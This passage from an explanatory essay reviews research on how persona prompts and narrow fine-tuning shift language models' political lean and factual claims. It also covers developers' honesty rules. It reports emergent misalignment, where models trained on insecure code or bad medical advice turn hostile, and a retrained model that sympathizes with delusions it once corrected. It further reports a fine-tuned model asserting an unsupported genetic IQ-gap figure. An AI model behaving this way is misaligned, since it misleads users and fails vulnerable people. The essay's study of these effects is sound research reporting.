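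A role can also return after it seems to have ended. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes an AI agent called Paul that lost the system-level instructions for its persona but could still see the conversation. When the user greeted it as usual, the agent treated Paul as somebody else and denied that it could talk to the user on Discord, the chat service they were using. The user replied, "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", and the agent apparently went back to speaking as Paul. A casual remark might revive a partisan role in the same way.

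The role may be fairly superficial, though. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. The features linked to the assistant's own traits stayed active when the model role-played in conversation, but not when it wrote characters in a story. Role-play also added a feature for immersion that was almost absent from ordinary answers. If partisan roles work the same way, a plain question might restore ordinary answers by ending the immersion.

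None of these results concerns political facts, so we don't know how likely a model is to give a partisan's estimate of the unemployment rate after a role-play. Earlier conversation can affect later answers, as the debates did in Bisbee and colleagues' experiment, although those chatbots had not been playing characters.

### How training differs from a prompt

A persona prompt gives the model extra text to read but leaves the model itself unchanged. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the example answers more likely. If θ stands for the original weights and θ′ for the adjusted ones, the two methods draw answers from different probabilities:

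persona prompt: p_θ(answer | persona, question)

fine-tuning: p_θ′(answer | question)

A persona lasts only until someone removes it from the prompt, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights and so affects every user of that model, including people who ask about subjects the training examples never mentioned. Chuang's fine-tuned models had no persona in their prompts.

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*) tested how far a political slant learned on one narrow subject spreads to others. (This is Robert Graham, not the Matthew Graham who studied expressive responding.) The team fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on right-leaning answers to 200 economics questions and another on left-leaning answers to the same questions. Claude Opus 4 wrote the answers in dry academic prose that named no parties or politicians, and the researchers checked that each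 answer was factually defensible.

They then asked both copies about unrelated subjects, such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. A language model scored the political lean of each answer on a scale spanning one point. Across these subjects, the left-leaning copy scored 0.168 further left than the original model, and the right-leaning copy scored 0.186 further right. Scores on control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed.

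Ordinary business material had a similar effect. Training GPT-4.1 on fifty answers in the style of a human resources consultant, which treated workplace conflicts as structural problems, moved it 0.152 to the left. Even a version trained on economics answers meant to be balanced ended up to the right of the original.

Language models from three other providers scored the answers almost identically, and a multiple-choice version gave the same pattern. On an outside test based on opinion surveys, however, the partisan score moved only from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and from 0.05 to 0.07 after left-leaning training. The effect looks much smaller on that test, although the scales differ. The effect was also smaller in Google's Gemma 3 12B.

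Graham and colleagues compared the effects of training a model and of prompting it with five of the training examples. On new economics questions, the prompt produced most of the shift that training did. On other subjects, training usually moved the answers much further, especially for the right-leaning copy of the model. Some of this difference may come from the amount of material, because the models were trained on up to 200 examples, four times each, and the prompt contained only five, once each.

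The direction of the political shift isn't always easy to predict. Models that Graham and colleagues trained to recommend country music moved to the right, and models trained to recommend pop, indie and hip-hop moved to the left. But *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) trained one model to prefer coastal teams and another to prefer Southern teams, and found no such split. Both models' political views changed substantially but usually ended up close to each other, and neither model became clearly liberal or conservative.

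### Do the facts change too?

Political lean is mostly a matter of attitudes, but a few of the answers suggest that these shifts can also change factual claims. One of the right-leaning economics models, asked about the writer Charles Murray's research, said that genetic differences explain about 70–80% of the gap between Black and White IQ scores. The evidence doesn't support that figure, and the original GPT-4.1 was dismissive of it. The right-leaning model had no persona and had trained only on economics. However, the prompt was leading and the researchers present the answer as an extreme example, so it is weak evidence of how often such claims appear.

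Training on a nonpartisan writing style provides a better-measured case. Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine, keeping the content the same. After GPT-4.1 was trained on the rewritten answers, it was less likely to correct people. Its score for pushing back on prompts from users with dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. When a user blamed a 5G tower for intrusive thoughts, the original model firmly corrected the mistake, while the retrained model sympathized.

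This resembles the changes in stated confidence described earlier, though part of the effect may be stylistic. The trained model's score on a separate credulity scale rose by 0.48 on health questions but also by 0.27 on neutral control questions, which suggests that the judge was partly scoring the wellness tone.

By analogy, a model trained on accurate economic commentary from one side might become less likely to correct that side's mistakes about unemployment. This is an inference, since none of these studies trained a model on partisans' survey answers and then checked its ordinary answers against official figures.

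### From bad advice to a changed view of the truth

Emergent misalignment is a more dramatic case of narrow training with broad effects. Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Other researchers have since produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice.

Researchers disagree about why this happens. Some have found persona features, which are activation patterns that correspond to a kind of character, and have shown that these help cause the effect. On this account, it is easier for a model to become a character who gives bad advice than to learn to give bad advice on a single subject. Another explanation is that features overlap in the activations, so training one also strengthens those near it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the question as open and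 notes that measurements can change substantially with the choice of judge or threshold, and can confuse misalignment with a general loss of ability.

Sturgeon and colleagues compared emergent misalignment with the historical role-play described earlier. They trained some copies of Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of a figure such as Darwin. Other copies got deeper character training, which taught the model to prefer in-character answers to its usual ones and then trained it on descriptions of itself as the character. The researchers trained another copy on bad medical advice.

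The first column below shows how far false claims moved toward the true side of a truth probe, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The second shows how often the model stood by a false claim in the challenge test described earlier. The third shows how often the model reasoned from a false claim when a further question depended on that claim.

| Training | Movement on the truth probe | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from the false claim |
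|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After simple training on in-character answers, the model reasoned from the false belief in about a third of later questions, more than how readily it withdrew the belief would suggest. Deeper character training also made the model reject true claims. Its rate of denying modern facts that the character's contemporaries would not have accepted was 37.5 percentage points higher than the original model's.

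The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the historical copies were tested on beliefs of their own era and the medical-advice copy on a different set of claims. The historical copies also kept a persona prompt throughout, so their results don't show what they would tell a user who wanted a plain answer. The medical-advice copy had no role to play, so its results are closer to showing that. Its probe figure comes from claims that denied or excused historical atrocities, and the probe's results for neutral facts hardly changed.

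If partisan training worked in a similar way, the model's answers might change on claims tied to a party's moral case, such as whether fraud decided an election, before they changed on dry statistics. This too is an inference from results on historical figures and bad medical advice. The training method may matter as much as the political content, since training on 300 in-character answers barely changed what Llama treated as true, while a more thorough method changed it more.

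The training that turns a model into an assistant may leave its partisan associations in place. In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), researchers artificially strengthened partisan features inside a language model, both before and after that training. On political prompts, the original model's text became partisan, while the assistant's text stayed balanced even though its internal partisan score moved by the same amount. The paper concludes that assistant training "severs" the path from these features to the text. That seems too strong, since a one-line persona prompt can make an assistant write as a partisan. If the associations are still there, a little further training might reconnect them to the text, which would help to explain why training on 200 economics answers had such broad effects.

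### What developers say should happen

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version of the company's rules for its models on October 29, 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the five core values in the rules is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

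OpenAI ranks the rules in its Model Spec by who may override them. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed "Do not lie" and "Assume an objective point of view" as user-level rules in the 2025 version. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that users can still explicitly override rules at that level. On this reading, a user who asks ChatGPT to play a Republican has permitted it to say things it would not otherwise assert, but a user who merely mentions being a Republican has not.

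Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, and role-play that a user has set up doesn't count as lying. On politics, Anthropic wants Claude to be balanced on contested questions and to state clear empirical facts plainly, even if some people find them unwelcome.

Under either set of rules, a simulated Republican may put unemployment at 7%, but the assistant should give the official rate once the role-play ends. The rules are harder to apply when the user and the model disagree about whether it has ended. Under OpenAI's new guidance on memory, as Mowshowitz summarizes it, the model should use a person's history without overgeneralizing from it. A model that remembers playing a Republican for someone presumably shouldn't conclude that the person is a Republican.

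A political voice set by a company fits the distinction less well, because the user didn't set up the role. People who ask a fact-checker whether a headline is true will take the verdict as a sincere assertion, whatever voice delivers it. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI said that customization should never override any principle above the lowest level, guidelines. It encouraged outside developers who build on its models to follow the same policy but did not require it.

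These documents describe what the companies want, and the models may behave differently. OpenAI writes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).
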